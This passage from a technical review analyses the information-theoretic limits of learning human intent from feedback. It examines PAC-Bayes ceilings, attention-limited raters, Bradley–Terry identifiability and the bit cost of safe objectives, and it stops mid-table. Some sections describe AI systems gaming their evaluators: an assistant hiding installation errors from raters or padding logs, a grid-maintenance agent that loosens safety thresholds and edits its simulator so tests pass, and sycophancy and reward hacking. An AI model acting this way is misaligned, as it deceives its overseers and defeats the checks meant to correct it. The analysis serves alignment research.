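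Counting rules doesn't work for a neural network, whose weights can vary continuously. PAC-Bayes theory instead assigns probabilities to the rules. A distribution Q, called the prior, spreads probability over them before training. Training produces a second distribution, P, and the learner draws its rule from P. The price of learning is now the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, D(P ‖ Q). If Q gives N rules equal probability and P puts everything on one of them, the divergence is log N, as before. The bound Cao uses is

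average risk under P ≤ average training loss under P + √((D(P ‖ Q) + log(1/δ)) / (2m)).

This formula's margin is slightly too small. Alquier proves a version whose margin is λ/(8m) + (D(P ‖ Q) + log(1/δ))/λ, where the analyst must fix the constant λ before seeing the data. The best λ would give Cao's formula, but it depends on the KL term, which depends on the data. Rigorous versions of the formula correct this by adding a term that grows only with the logarithm of m, so the flaw matters little in large datasets. The version averaged over datasets doesn't have this flaw, because the average KL term is a fixed number.

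Capacity comes in through that average. Write θ for the trained parameters and p(θ) for their distribution over all the datasets that could have come up. Cao shows that, on average over datasets,

D(P ‖ Q) ≤ mC + m · I(U;S) + ρ + D(p(θ) ‖ Q).

The first two terms cover what the labels and the contexts can reveal about the m intents. The third, ρ, is an assumed limit on how much else the parameters retain about the dataset. The last term measures how far the usual result of training is from the prior.

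### Why the ceiling stays high

The KL term in the PAC-Bayes bound is divided by 2m. Its capacity part, mC, grows in proportion to m, so dividing leaves C/2, and the margin can't fall below √(C/2) however many labels there are. With C measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), this minimum is 0.20 for a capacity of 0.119 bits per label and 0.59 for a full bit. In an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with a fixed KL term, the margin would shrink to zero as m grew.

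A better channel also makes the ceiling higher. Suppose that one of two answers is the right one, with even odds, and that the learner simply follows the label. Even if all the other terms in the bound are zero, the ceiling is the true error plus the minimum margin:

| Accuracy of the label | True error | Minimum margin | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
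| 90% | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The last row has the highest ceiling, even though its labels are perfect and the learner never errs. However accurate the labels are, the ceiling never falls below 0.50, the error from choosing at random. This follows from an inequality between KL divergence and another measure of distance, which Scarlett and Cevher list among their tools. For a label that is wrong with probability f, the inequality implies that √(C/2) is at least ½ − f, so adding the true error f gives at least ½.

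The table uses the average KL term. To get a guarantee for a particular dataset, Cao divides that average by η, the small probability of failure that the guarantee allows. If η is 0.1, the minimum margin rises to 0.64 for the label with 0.119 bits and to 1.86 for the label with one bit. A margin of 1.86 provides no guarantee, because no loss can exceed 1.

The bound is weak here because it replaces the KL term with a quantity that grows with every new label, not because of PAC-Bayes theory itself. The rule "follow the label" needs no training, so its KL term can be zero, and the original PAC-Bayes bound would bound its error by 0.30 plus a margin that vanishes as labels accumulate.

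Cao's own suggestion for limiting ρ makes this replacement unnecessary. He proposes compressing the trained parameters to one of K possible values, so that ρ is at most log K. But the parameters can then hold at most log K nats about the dataset, including everything about the intents. The average KL term is therefore at most log K plus the prior term, a bound that doesn't involve capacity.

The calculation would also change if a single intent persisted over all the labels. If there are 1024 possible intents, the parameters can contain at most 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, of information about which one it is. That total replaces mC + m · I(U;S) and contributes only 0.019 to the margin for 10,000 labels. Whether the whole ceiling then falls depends on ρ and the prior term.

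### Whether both bounds describe the same error

Cao calls the space between the floor and the ceiling the "Alignment Performance Interval". The bounds form an interval only if they apply to the same risk. But the floor applies to loss measured against what the person wants, U, while the ceiling applies to a loss computable from the feedback and the context, because the data don't contain U. If that loss counts disagreements with the labels, a learner that always follows the label has zero loss even if 30% of the labels are wrong.

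Cao recognizes this and gives two conditions that together solve it. The dataset has to come from the same mixture of M equally likely intents as the floor, and the learner's loss has to be the "canonical" one:

ℓ*(y, s, a) = E[ℓ(U, a) | Y = y, S = s].

This is the average loss of action a over all the intents the person might have, weighted by each intent's probability given the feedback and the context. Its average over the data equals the true risk by definition.

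Unfortunately, the learner can't compute the canonical loss, because its weights are the posterior over intents, which depends on how common each intent is and how often raters err. In the two-answer example, the canonical loss of following a label is 0.30 if labels are right 70% of the time. An analyst who believed the labels were right 90% of the time would compute 0.10 and certify a third of the true error. If each pair had only one label and the intents were evenly split, no number of labels would expose the mistake. Estimating rater accuracy would take other evidence, such as questions with known answers.

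Cao also connects the bounds under a looser condition, which requires that, for every action and every label, the true loss is on average at most α times an observable loss plus a constant β. Verifying this condition requires knowing the same posterior. The two-sided bound is therefore a theorem about an idealized learner, and a laboratory could not calculate it from its preference data.

### Signal, residual and sycophancy

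The last part of the argument concerns what a learner picks up from its dataset. For m intents U₁ to U_m, written Uᵐ, Cao splits the information in the trained parameters exactly in two:

I(data; θ) = I(Uᵐ; θ) + I(data; θ | Uᵐ).

Cao divides the information that the learner's parameters contain about the dataset into signal and residual. The signal is information about what people wanted, and it is at most mC + m · I(U;S). The residual is everything else, which he describes as the noise and bias of the channel. Cao argues that once the learner has used up the available signal, further optimization fits the residual. He connects this with sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, and with reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

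The split is proved, but the connection with sycophancy is an interpretation. The equation does not imply that a learner absorbs the signal before the residual, or that longer training increases the residual.

Cao arrives at the idea by considering a learner whose training loss is close to zero although the error floor is high. Both bounds could then hold only if the KL term were large. With the canonical loss, this situation can arise only by chance. In the two-answer example with 70% accuracy, each label adds at least 0.30 to the total whatever the learner does, so the average training loss can't be near zero. With a loss that counts disagreements with the labels, the average can be near zero, but then the ceiling limits disagreement while the floor limits a different quantity. If the constants α and β link the two losses, β has to be large enough to cover the difference, so the KL term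 still need not grow.

The residual also includes information that is neither noise nor bias. The dataset contains prompts and candidate answers as well as labels, so the parameters may retain facts about the prompts that don't depend on anyone's intent. Those facts count as residual even if they are useful.

A more serious problem is that mutual information only measures what varies. Suppose all raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, and that every dataset large enough to train on shows this. Every training run would then produce a model that flatters people. Knowing which dataset a laboratory used would not help an observer predict whether its model flatters, so this tendency adds nothing to I(data; θ) and is part of neither the signal nor the residual. In Cao's bound, it would appear in the last term, D(p(θ) ‖ Q), which measures how far the usual result of training is from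 the prior. The residual can capture accidents of one dataset, such as a few mistaken labels that a model memorized, but not sycophancy caused by a bias that all raters share.

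## Errors that more labels cannot remove

More labels reduce random error, but they can't correct a distortion that all raters share or distinguish between intents that produce the same labels. In the preprint *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) traces both problems to attention. Raters with little time check what is quick to check, such as fluency and length, and may miss a fault that takes effort to find. Xing adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry model, one for how closely the rater looked and one for which response they favored before looking.

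### A choice rule for limited attention

The idea comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people decide how much to find out before they choose. A rater doesn't know the facts ω that matter for a pair, such as whether a cited study exists, but can learn about them at a cost. They pick a rule π(a | ω), the probability of choosing answer a when the facts are ω, that maximizes

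E[u(a, ω)] − κ · I(ω; a).

Here u is the rater's payoff, I is the mutual information between the facts and the choice (in nats), and κ is the effort required per nat. Choosing without looking takes no effort, while making a choice that follows the facts closely takes a lot.

Let π̄(a) be how often the rater chooses a overall. Making answer a slightly more likely when the facts are ω gains u(a, ω) and costs κ log[π(a | ω)/π̄(a)]. At the best rule, gain minus cost must be the same for both answers, or the rater could do better by shifting probability from one to the other. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

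log[π(1 | ω)/π(0 | ω)] = log[π̄(1)/π̄(0)] + (1/κ) · [u(1, ω) − u(0, ω)].

Xing writes this as

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find between the two answers after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier, β, equals 1/κ, so choices barely respond to Δ when getting information takes a lot of effort. The default, η, is the rater's leaning before they look at the answers. With no default and Δ = 2, raters choose the better answer 88% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 0.1.

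The derivation covers only raters who are unsure of the facts and sometimes choose each answer. If a rater gains 1 by choosing the better answer and is 90% sure in advance which one it is, the formula stops applying when κ is above 0.455, because the rater then does best to always choose the answer they already favor, without examining either one. Xing therefore treats the rule as a reduced form, motivated by rational inattention but not derived from it, and uses η to also capture the effects of order, format and anything that catches the eye. The results below hold for any rater who follows the rule, whatever the reason, but the theory alone can't show that real raters follow it.

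Under this rule, raters may split almost evenly either because the answers are about equally good or because one is much better in a way few people notice. A gap of 0.2 with β = 1 and a gap of 4 with β = 0.05 both give log-odds of 0.2, so 55% of raters choose the better answer in either case. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a gap of 0.2. More labels would measure the 55% more precisely without revealing which explanation is right. For Xing, the danger lies in hidden differences, because a reward model would score a fluent answer with a subtle error almost as high as a correct one.

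### When no set of scores fits

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up. If A beats B with log-odds of 1 (73%) and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2 (88%). Xing proves that one set of scores can reproduce all the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers, where reversing a comparison changes its sign. If such scores exist, each score on a cycle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can give one answer a score of zero and find the others by adding log-odds along any path, since every path to an answer gives the same total.

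Equal attention to every pair passes this test, because it multiplies all the scores by the same β. Some defaults pass it too. If raters lean toward bullet points, the score of answer i is βR_i + b_i, where R_i is the answer's real value and b_i is what its formatting is worth to them. These scores fit perfectly, and the reward model learns to favor bullet points. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the scores reflect what raters would want on reflection.

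Unequal attention usually fails the test. (In a study of votes on chatbots, Xing finds cycles that don't sum to zero, though pooling different voters could also cause them.) Developers can still fit scores to such data, and the fitted ranking may be wrong even if the majority is right on every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, because raters easily see what is wrong with C when it appears next to B. If raters compare each pair equally often and C's score is set to zero, then for small ε the best fit solves

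2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε,

which gives r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. The fit puts B above A.

For ε = 0.4, solving the exact equations gives scores of 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B:

| Pair | True gap | β | Raters who choose the better answer | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

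When all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 and B wins 40 + 88 = 128. B ranks first because it beats C so often. The reversal disappears once ε exceeds about 0.63, the value at which A beats B 65% of the time.

The fitted ranking also depends on which pairs the developers chose. In the table's example, A would rank first if more than about 42% of the comparisons were between A and B, with the rest divided equally, even though the raters' preferences were unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a matching result without any theory of attention. They prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choices are closest to the observed ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often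 it appears.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that scores fit exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then the log of how much more likely it is to be a winner than a loser. A laboratory could meet this condition by generating "good" answers with one model and "bad" answers with another. The scores would then fit perfectly, but they would only reflect which model probably wrote each answer, whether or not people prefer it.

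### Separating value, attention and defaults

A more flexible model than Bradley–Terry can reproduce the choices in the table, but it still has to divide each log-odds between η, β and Δ. Xing shows that the data don't determine how. Take any values v_i for the answers and any attention multipliers β_ij, and set each pair's default to

η_ij = log-odds_ij − β_ij(v_i − v_j).

The model then matches every choice probability exactly, because it has a free default for every pair and only one observed number per pair to fit.

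In the version without defaults, values of 2, 1 and 0 explain the choices in the table, and so do values of 10, 9 and 0 with other multipliers. But all the values that fit put A above B and B above C, because β can't be negative. A learner that followed the majority on each pair, instead of fitting scores, would also get the order right. Xing's warning that better models and more data can't recover the ranking therefore depends on defaults. Without them, enough labels determine the order of the answers raters compared, and only the sizes of the gaps remain unknown.

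Raters' default leanings can even cause a learner to rank two answers in the wrong order. Suppose raters lean toward the more confident answer by 0.5 in log-odds, but the less confident answer is better by enough to move them 0.3 the other way. Then only 45% of raters choose the better answer, and collecting more labels makes the learner more certain of the wrong ranking.

Developers can separate some of these terms with a different experiment. If raters see each pair in both orders, averaging the two log-odds cancels any preference for the answer on the left. It doesn't cancel a preference for confident wording, because the wording moves with the answer. To separate that preference, developers could have some raters judge the pair quickly and others carefully. If the default stays the same while attention rises from β₁ to β₂, the log-odds shift by (β₂ − β₁)Δ, toward the better answer. A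 fixed default is a strong assumption, since in the theory of rational inattention the default itself depends on κ.

Researchers could estimate β from pairs with a known gap, such as a correct answer and a copy with a planted mistake, if raters attend to similar pairs in the same way. Xing also recommends recording response times, which may contain information about attention that the labels don't.

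### What low attention costs

Low attention reduces the information in each label even when the learner knows β and there is no default. Xing calculates that, for small β, one label carries about β² · Var(Δ)/8 nats about the gap, so information falls with the square of attention. If the gap is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a label carries 0.160 bits at β = 1, 0.044 bits at β = ½ and 0.011 bits at β = ¼. The labels look equally random in all three cases, with an entropy of exactly 1 bit.

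Now suppose the learner only needs to know which of two answers is better, so it has to tell Δ = δ from Δ = −δ. The KL divergence between the label distributions in these two cases is βδ · tanh(βδ/2), which is at most (βδ)²/2. It adds up over independent labels, and a test with an error rate of at most α needs a total of at least 2(1 − 2α)². The required number of labels is therefore

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²).

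With βδ = 0.2, a learner needs at least 64 labels to reach an error rate of 10%. A learner that follows the majority would need about 165. Halving attention roughly quadruples both numbers, to 256 and about 655.

This helps decide how to use raters' time. If raters take twice as long over each pair, they produce half as many labels. The total information then stays the same if β rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%, so slower labelling is worthwhile if β rises by more than that. Xing uses Fano's inequality to extend the argument to any finite list of possible reward functions. There too, the minimum error depends on the total information in the labels, and each label contributes roughly in proportion to β².

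### Error floors from human supervision

In a paper on human supervision, Rodriguez Dominguez argues that a learner trained mainly on human feedback has an error floor that no amount of data, computing power or model size can remove. He derives such floors in six mathematical frameworks, though the derivations differ a lot in quality.

His main theorem states that if a learner reaches the lowest possible loss on human feedback, its error on the real target exceeds the best achievable error by at least γ > 0. But he defines γ as the smallest such gap among all rules with that lowest loss, and he assumes it is positive. The proof adds only that training converges to one of those rules. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether human feedback has an error floor, because it assumes one. His PAC-Bayes version also assumes a positive gap.

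The assumption can also fail when feedback is poor. Suppose each question has one right answer out of two, and labels are wrong 30% of the time at random. The rule that agrees with the labels most often then always gives the right answer, so with enough data the error floor is zero. This example contradicts Rodriguez Dominguez's claims that a floor exists whenever the feedback doesn't fully determine the target, and that random noise is one component of that floor.

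His theorem about RLHF is false as stated. He writes the objective that raters reward as U_H = U + B, where U is the true utility of a policy and B is the bias in human judgment. He claims that if B isn't constant, maximizing U_H must lead to a policy that doesn't have the highest true utility. But if the bias equals the true utility, three policies worth 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 2, 4 and 6. The bias varies, yet the third policy is best on both scales. The proof goes wrong where he appeals to "symmetry" to show that the two optimal policies have equal bias and then extends this to all policies.

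Suppose the biased score of a policy is U + B, its true utility plus a bias. If π* is the policy with the highest true utility and π_H the one with the highest biased score, then U(π*) − U(π_H) ≤ B(π_H) − B(π*). The loss in true utility can't exceed the advantage that the bias gives to the chosen policy. Even a large bias does harm only when it changes which policy ranks first.

The information-theoretic version derives its conclusion instead of assuming it. It uses the rate–distortion function, R(D), which is the least information needed to reproduce a target with an average error of D. If the feedback carries C bits about the target, the data processing inequality implies R(D) ≤ C, which sets a minimum on D. For example, suppose people's ideal answer lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words. For squared error, R(D) is ½ log₂(100²/D), so one bit of feedback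 leaves a typical (root-mean-square) error of at least 50 words, and two bits leave at least 25. Unlike Cao's bound, which needs a list of well-separated intents, this one applies to targets that vary continuously.

As with Cao's bound, this floor falls as labels accumulate if the person's ideal length stays the same. It remains only if the total information is limited to less than the target requires. Another of Rodriguez Dominguez's theorems describes such a case, where two targets produce the same feedback. If 30% of the people who send a certain prompt want one thing and 70% want another, and their labels are identical, a learner that must choose between the two will be wrong at least 30% of the time on that prompt.

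His remedy is a source of information that doesn't pass through the rater, such as running a program to see whether it works. If that source determines the target completely, the floor disappears. He tests this in experiments that combine human feedback with automatic checks.

### Inferring what fallible people want

Xing's rule doesn't allow β to be negative, so it excludes raters who systematically choose the answer they like less. If β could be negative, a gap of Δ seen with attention β would look the same as a gap of −Δ seen with attention −β. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe the general form of this problem for human behavior.

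Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and limits. An observer who knows exactly how the person will act in every situation still can't separate the two, because any reward function fits any behavior with a suitable planner. The person may be fully rational and acting to get what they want, perfectly anti-rational and acting to get the opposite, or acting from habit and wanting nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, the outcome is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the behavior.

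Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help with this kind of ambiguity. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The three explanations above are among the simplest by this measure, because each needs little more than a description of the behavior. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account produces a second account of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want. Their argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

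They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that no observation of behavior can supply, such as that raters usually try to choose what they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model makes a very strong assumption of this kind. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine what a learner could find out under this assumption from unlimited data about agents that act over many steps. If raters compare complete runs and follow the model exactly, their choices determine the total reward of every possible run up to a constant. The learner may still not know at which step the reward arrives, but this doesn't change which behavior is best in that environment.

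Comparisons can show how much more a person values one outcome than another only if raters make mistakes, since perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0 to one person and 10, 2 and 0 to another. Both people rank them the same way. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on average to each of them, so the first person would rather have the middle outcome and the second would rather toss the coin.

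Error rates can measure gaps only if β is the same for every pair. If attention varies, a high error rate may reflect a small gap or carelessness. Skalse and colleagues describe questions that avoid this problem by asking people to compare gambles instead of single outcomes. If the answers are consistent and follow average reward, the order of the gambles determines the relative sizes of the gaps, so error rates aren't needed. In the example, one question about the coin toss distinguishes the two people. They also prove that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each can distinguish something the other can't.

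### Raters who see only part of the behavior

Careful raters can also mislead a learner if they don't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can discard error messages before the user sees them. The rater reads the log and forms a belief about what happened, written B(s | o) for events s and observations o. The paper assumes that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, but compares the average value of what they believe happened in each case.

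Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. A rater who sees a log without errors believes there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so they value the log at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They value a log with an error at −1. If two assistants both fail and one hides the error, the rater prefers that assistant by 1.6 points and chooses it 83% of the time. The reward model learns to favor hiding errors, and more labels from raters like this one reinforce that preference.

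Lang and colleagues prove that if training picks the policy that looks best to raters, and that policy is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of two faults, provided that each course of events always produces the same observations. The chosen policy looks at least as good as an optimal one but is worth less, so its appearance exceeds its value by more. Compared with the optimal policy, it must therefore either make raters overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation, or make raters underestimate it less while being worth less, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Hiding errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and an assistant that fills its log with needless detail to prove that it did the work shows overjustification.

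The problem disappears if raters know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly, because they would then not overestimate the chance of success when a log shows no errors. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic and ask what a learner could do if it knew the rater's beliefs. In the example, the learner would know that the rater takes an error-free log to mean an 80% chance of success. The 1.6-point preference is then 0.8 times the difference between success and failure, so that difference is 2 points. Hiding the error gains nothing, as long as a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one.

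Knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough to recover what the rater wants. Suppose some installations work but leave a security hole, and the rater thinks an error-free log could come from one of them. The same preference now depends on two unknown differences in value, and many combinations fit. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback determines the total value of each course of events up to a constant and a set of leftover possibilities they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is empty in some environments, but in others it is large enough that a learner could do arbitrarily badly. Their small experiments show that modelling what the rater can't see may improve the result.

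Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe raters' beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or how polite an answer is. People probably don't hold probabilities over every sequence of events, and nobody could write such beliefs down for a real task. In this model, raters judge an observation by adding up the values they place on the features they believe are present. The ambiguity in their feedback disappears if the combinations of features they believe in are varied enough to reconstruct all the combinations that can really occur. For example, if raters always take polite answers to be correct and rude ones to be wrong, their feedback can't show how much they value politeness by itself.

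Lang and Forré prove that a learner can use a broader belief model in place of the exact one if the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they don't test it.

Feedback can't confirm that the belief model is right, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching on video approved when the hand was only in front of it. The raters may have wanted a grasp and believed they saw one, or they may have seen correctly and liked what the hand was doing. We are confident in the first explanation only because we know what the raters had been asked to judge.

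## How many bits a person's intent takes

Whether human feedback is a narrow channel depends on how much information it has to carry. Some theoretical estimates of that amount are very high, but they mostly assume that the learner can't predict a person's wishes from anything it already has. A model trained on a large amount of human writing can predict many of them.

### Exact and approximate matches

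Cao measures the complexity of intent by log₂ M, where M is the number of intents the learner has to tell apart. If the intents are equally likely, this is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one. For example, ten requirements with two options each give 1024 combinations, so identifying one takes ten questions. If some intents are more common than others, fewer bits are needed on average. Suppose that for each requirement, 90% of people want the same option, independently of their other choices. The entropy of the 1024 combinations is then only 10 × 0.469 = 4.69 bits, so log₂ M is more than twice the average number of bits needed.

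The value of log₂ M also depends on how finely an analyst divides people's wishes. If someone may want an answer of any length up to 1,000 words, and an error of up to 50 words doesn't matter, ten target lengths are enough and identifying one takes 3.3 bits. If the error can be at most 5 words, 100 targets are needed and identifying one takes 6.6 bits. A finer list has a larger M and a smaller separation between neighbouring intents, which have opposite effects on the error floor. Cao therefore defines an "information wall" as the highest floor that any list in a given class produces.

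The rate–distortion function measures demand without a list. If d(u, a) is the error of action a for someone who wants u, then

R(D) = min I(U;A), over all rules p(a | u) whose average error is at most D.

A rule that always finds the exact intent needs all h(U) bits, and a rule that ignores the intent needs none. For ten evenly split requirements, with the error counted as the share of requirements missed, R(D) is 10 · (1 − h(D)):

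| Requirements missed, on average | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 |
| 1 of 10 | 5.31 |
| 2 of 10 | 2.78 |
| 3 of 10 | 1.19 |
| 5 of 10 (guessing) | 0 |

How many bits a person's intent takes depends heavily on whether near misses are acceptable. Accepting one miss in ten nearly halves the number of bits needed. One bit of feedback per person can lower the average number of misses from 5 to 3.16 at best, and only if a sender encodes many people's wishes together. If each person's wishes are encoded separately, the most useful yes-or-no answer leaves an average of 3.77 misses. If even a single miss counts as failure, a learner with one bit fails at least 80% of the time.

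### The price of a safe objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a safe objective for a very capable agent would take an impractical number of bits. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment completely, but it maximizes a proxy r̂, such as a reward model trained on labels, instead of the designer's true reward function r*. They measure the information required as I(r*; r̂), the information that the proxy contains about the true reward. A proxy based on a k-bit message can contain at most k bits of this information.

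Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the reward. For example, a robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the value of having a capable agent maximize a reward function chosen with the same lack of knowledge. They expect V̄ to be much lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

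A simplified case shows where the bits come from. Each outcome is safe with probability q, independently of the others. Only a fraction p of outcomes will turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to fix the proxy before knowing which. We can imagine sorting the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, exactly one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in every group. Raising that chance from q to V† takes at least D(V† ‖ q) bits per group, where D is the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads. Over all the groups,

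I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ q).

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and V† is ½, each group takes about 4 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the total is about 4 million bits, or 34 million labels that are each right 70% of the time. The general theorem has the same form, but p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could produce any single outcome, and V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the reward replaces q.

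Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could correct either fault after finding it, but there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

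That estimate goes beyond what the theorem implies. By the paper's own analysis, the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description would be. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, finding one takes about ten bits, even if describing it fully would take a terabyte. Finding one takes a terabyte only if safe outcomes are as rare as one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. They may be that rare among random arrangements of the world, but the paper doesn't estimate how rare they are.

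The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so a learner told that one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes form known clusters with the same reward inside each. They argue that the factor 1/p hardly changes, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. The result depends on this correlation. If each outcome instead had its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and a cluster contained ten million outcomes, the agent could reach at least one outcome in any given cluster with a probability of 99.995%, and the lower bound would fall from millions of bits to a handful. There are many ways to keep a grid running safely, and a very capable agent could probably find one.

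The number of bits needed depends as much on timing as on similarity. In the simplified case, a designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose that agents keep learning about preferences while they act, and ask about outcomes they are unsure of. This would help only if people could judge those outcomes.

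Their other remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimizes, using a KL penalty like the one in preference training. They prove that for any positive number of bits, some proxy and penalty strength achieve a value above V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how to find that proxy or how large the improvement would be.

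### Agreement among many parties

Nayebi's lower bound on communication applies to N agents, some human and some artificial, who have to agree on K objectives (Nayebi writes M, which could be confused with the number of intents here). Each objective gives a value to each of a task's D possible states. The agents may start with different beliefs, and they exchange messages until, for each objective, their expected values differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the published abstract, Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable".

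An early version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) contains a lower bound, for the hardest cases, on the number of bits N agents must exchange to agree on K objectives within ε. The bound is proportional to K · N² · log(1/ε). In the proof, each agent has a private number, and the agents must agree on the scaled sum. Two agents must exchange at least log₂(0.95/0.02) = 5.6 bits to agree within 0.01 with 95% probability. Nayebi then multiplies the two-agent bound by the number of pairs and the number of objectives.

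Multiplying by the number of pairs counts the same bits many times. 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, which gives about 27,600 bits per objective. But 99 of the agents could each send the remaining agent their number, rounded to 13 bits. That agent could add them all up, including its own, and send the total, rounded to 15 bits, to each of the others. All 100 would then agree to within 0.01 after exchanging 2,772 bits. As the group grows, this method needs about N · log(N/ε) bits, which grows more slowly than N². So the lower bound in the 2025 version can't hold for large groups on the example its proof uses.

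The factor K is easier to defend, because the private numbers for different objectives are independent, so agreement on one doesn't help with the next. But this independence resembles the assumption about rewards in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. Real objectives overlap. For example, someone who wants honest answers about medicine probably wants them about law too.

Nayebi also proves an upper bound. Two agents with one objective can agree after a number of messages proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The first term, D, covers the messages needed to bring their different beliefs to a common starting point. D can be enormous because the number of task states may grow exponentially with the length of the input. Agents who start with a shared prior can skip this step, and an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that they need at most a number of messages proportional to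 1/(δε²), however many states there are. The upper bound doesn't prove that agents without a shared prior need as many messages as it allows, but it does suggest how much communication common background knowledge could make unnecessary.

### What the learner already knows

Information theorists call knowledge that the receiver already has "side information". Describing X exactly takes h(X) bits on average, but only h(X | Y) bits if the receiver knows Y and the sender encodes many cases together. Nixon calculates the saving in a simulation of his example, where the sender distinguishes 781 classes of past observations and the receiver 289. When the agents follow a near-optimal policy, the sender's classes have an entropy of 2.39 bits per step. The receiver already knows its own coarser classes, so the sender needs to send only 0.08 of those bits. The ratio of the two counts would have suggested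 1.43 bits. The simulation doesn't measure anything about people, but it shows how far an estimate based on counting possibilities can exceed the number of bits needed.

To turn a demand in bits into a number of labels, we also need to know how many bits a label carries. Nixon gives 1 to 2 bits per comparison when people also say how strongly they prefer an answer. A choice between two answers alone can carry at most 1 bit, as he acknowledges. A five-point scale could carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and he lowers the figure to allow for noise. He calls the range a modelling assumption.

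Cao's error floor leaves out side information about which intent on the list a person has. His proof makes the index J of the intent independent of the context S, so that h(J | S) = log₂ M. Without this assumption, the learner starts with only log₂ M − I(J;S) bits of uncertainty, and the same steps give

P_e ≥ 1 − (C + I(J;S) + 1)/log₂ M.

If the prompt supplies 7 of the 10 bits that describe a person's requirements, the floor after a one-bit label is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, instead of 0.8. Prior information also helps with an intent that persists, such as the hospital's house style. If background knowledge supplies 7 of the 10 bits, the floor reaches zero after 17 labels instead of 76.

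A floor of 0.1 doesn't mean that the learner can reach an error of 0.1. The lowest possible error depends on how the seven bits are spread over prompts:

| What the prompt reveals | Floor from the average | Floor worked out prompt by prompt | Lowest error with one perfect yes-or-no answer |
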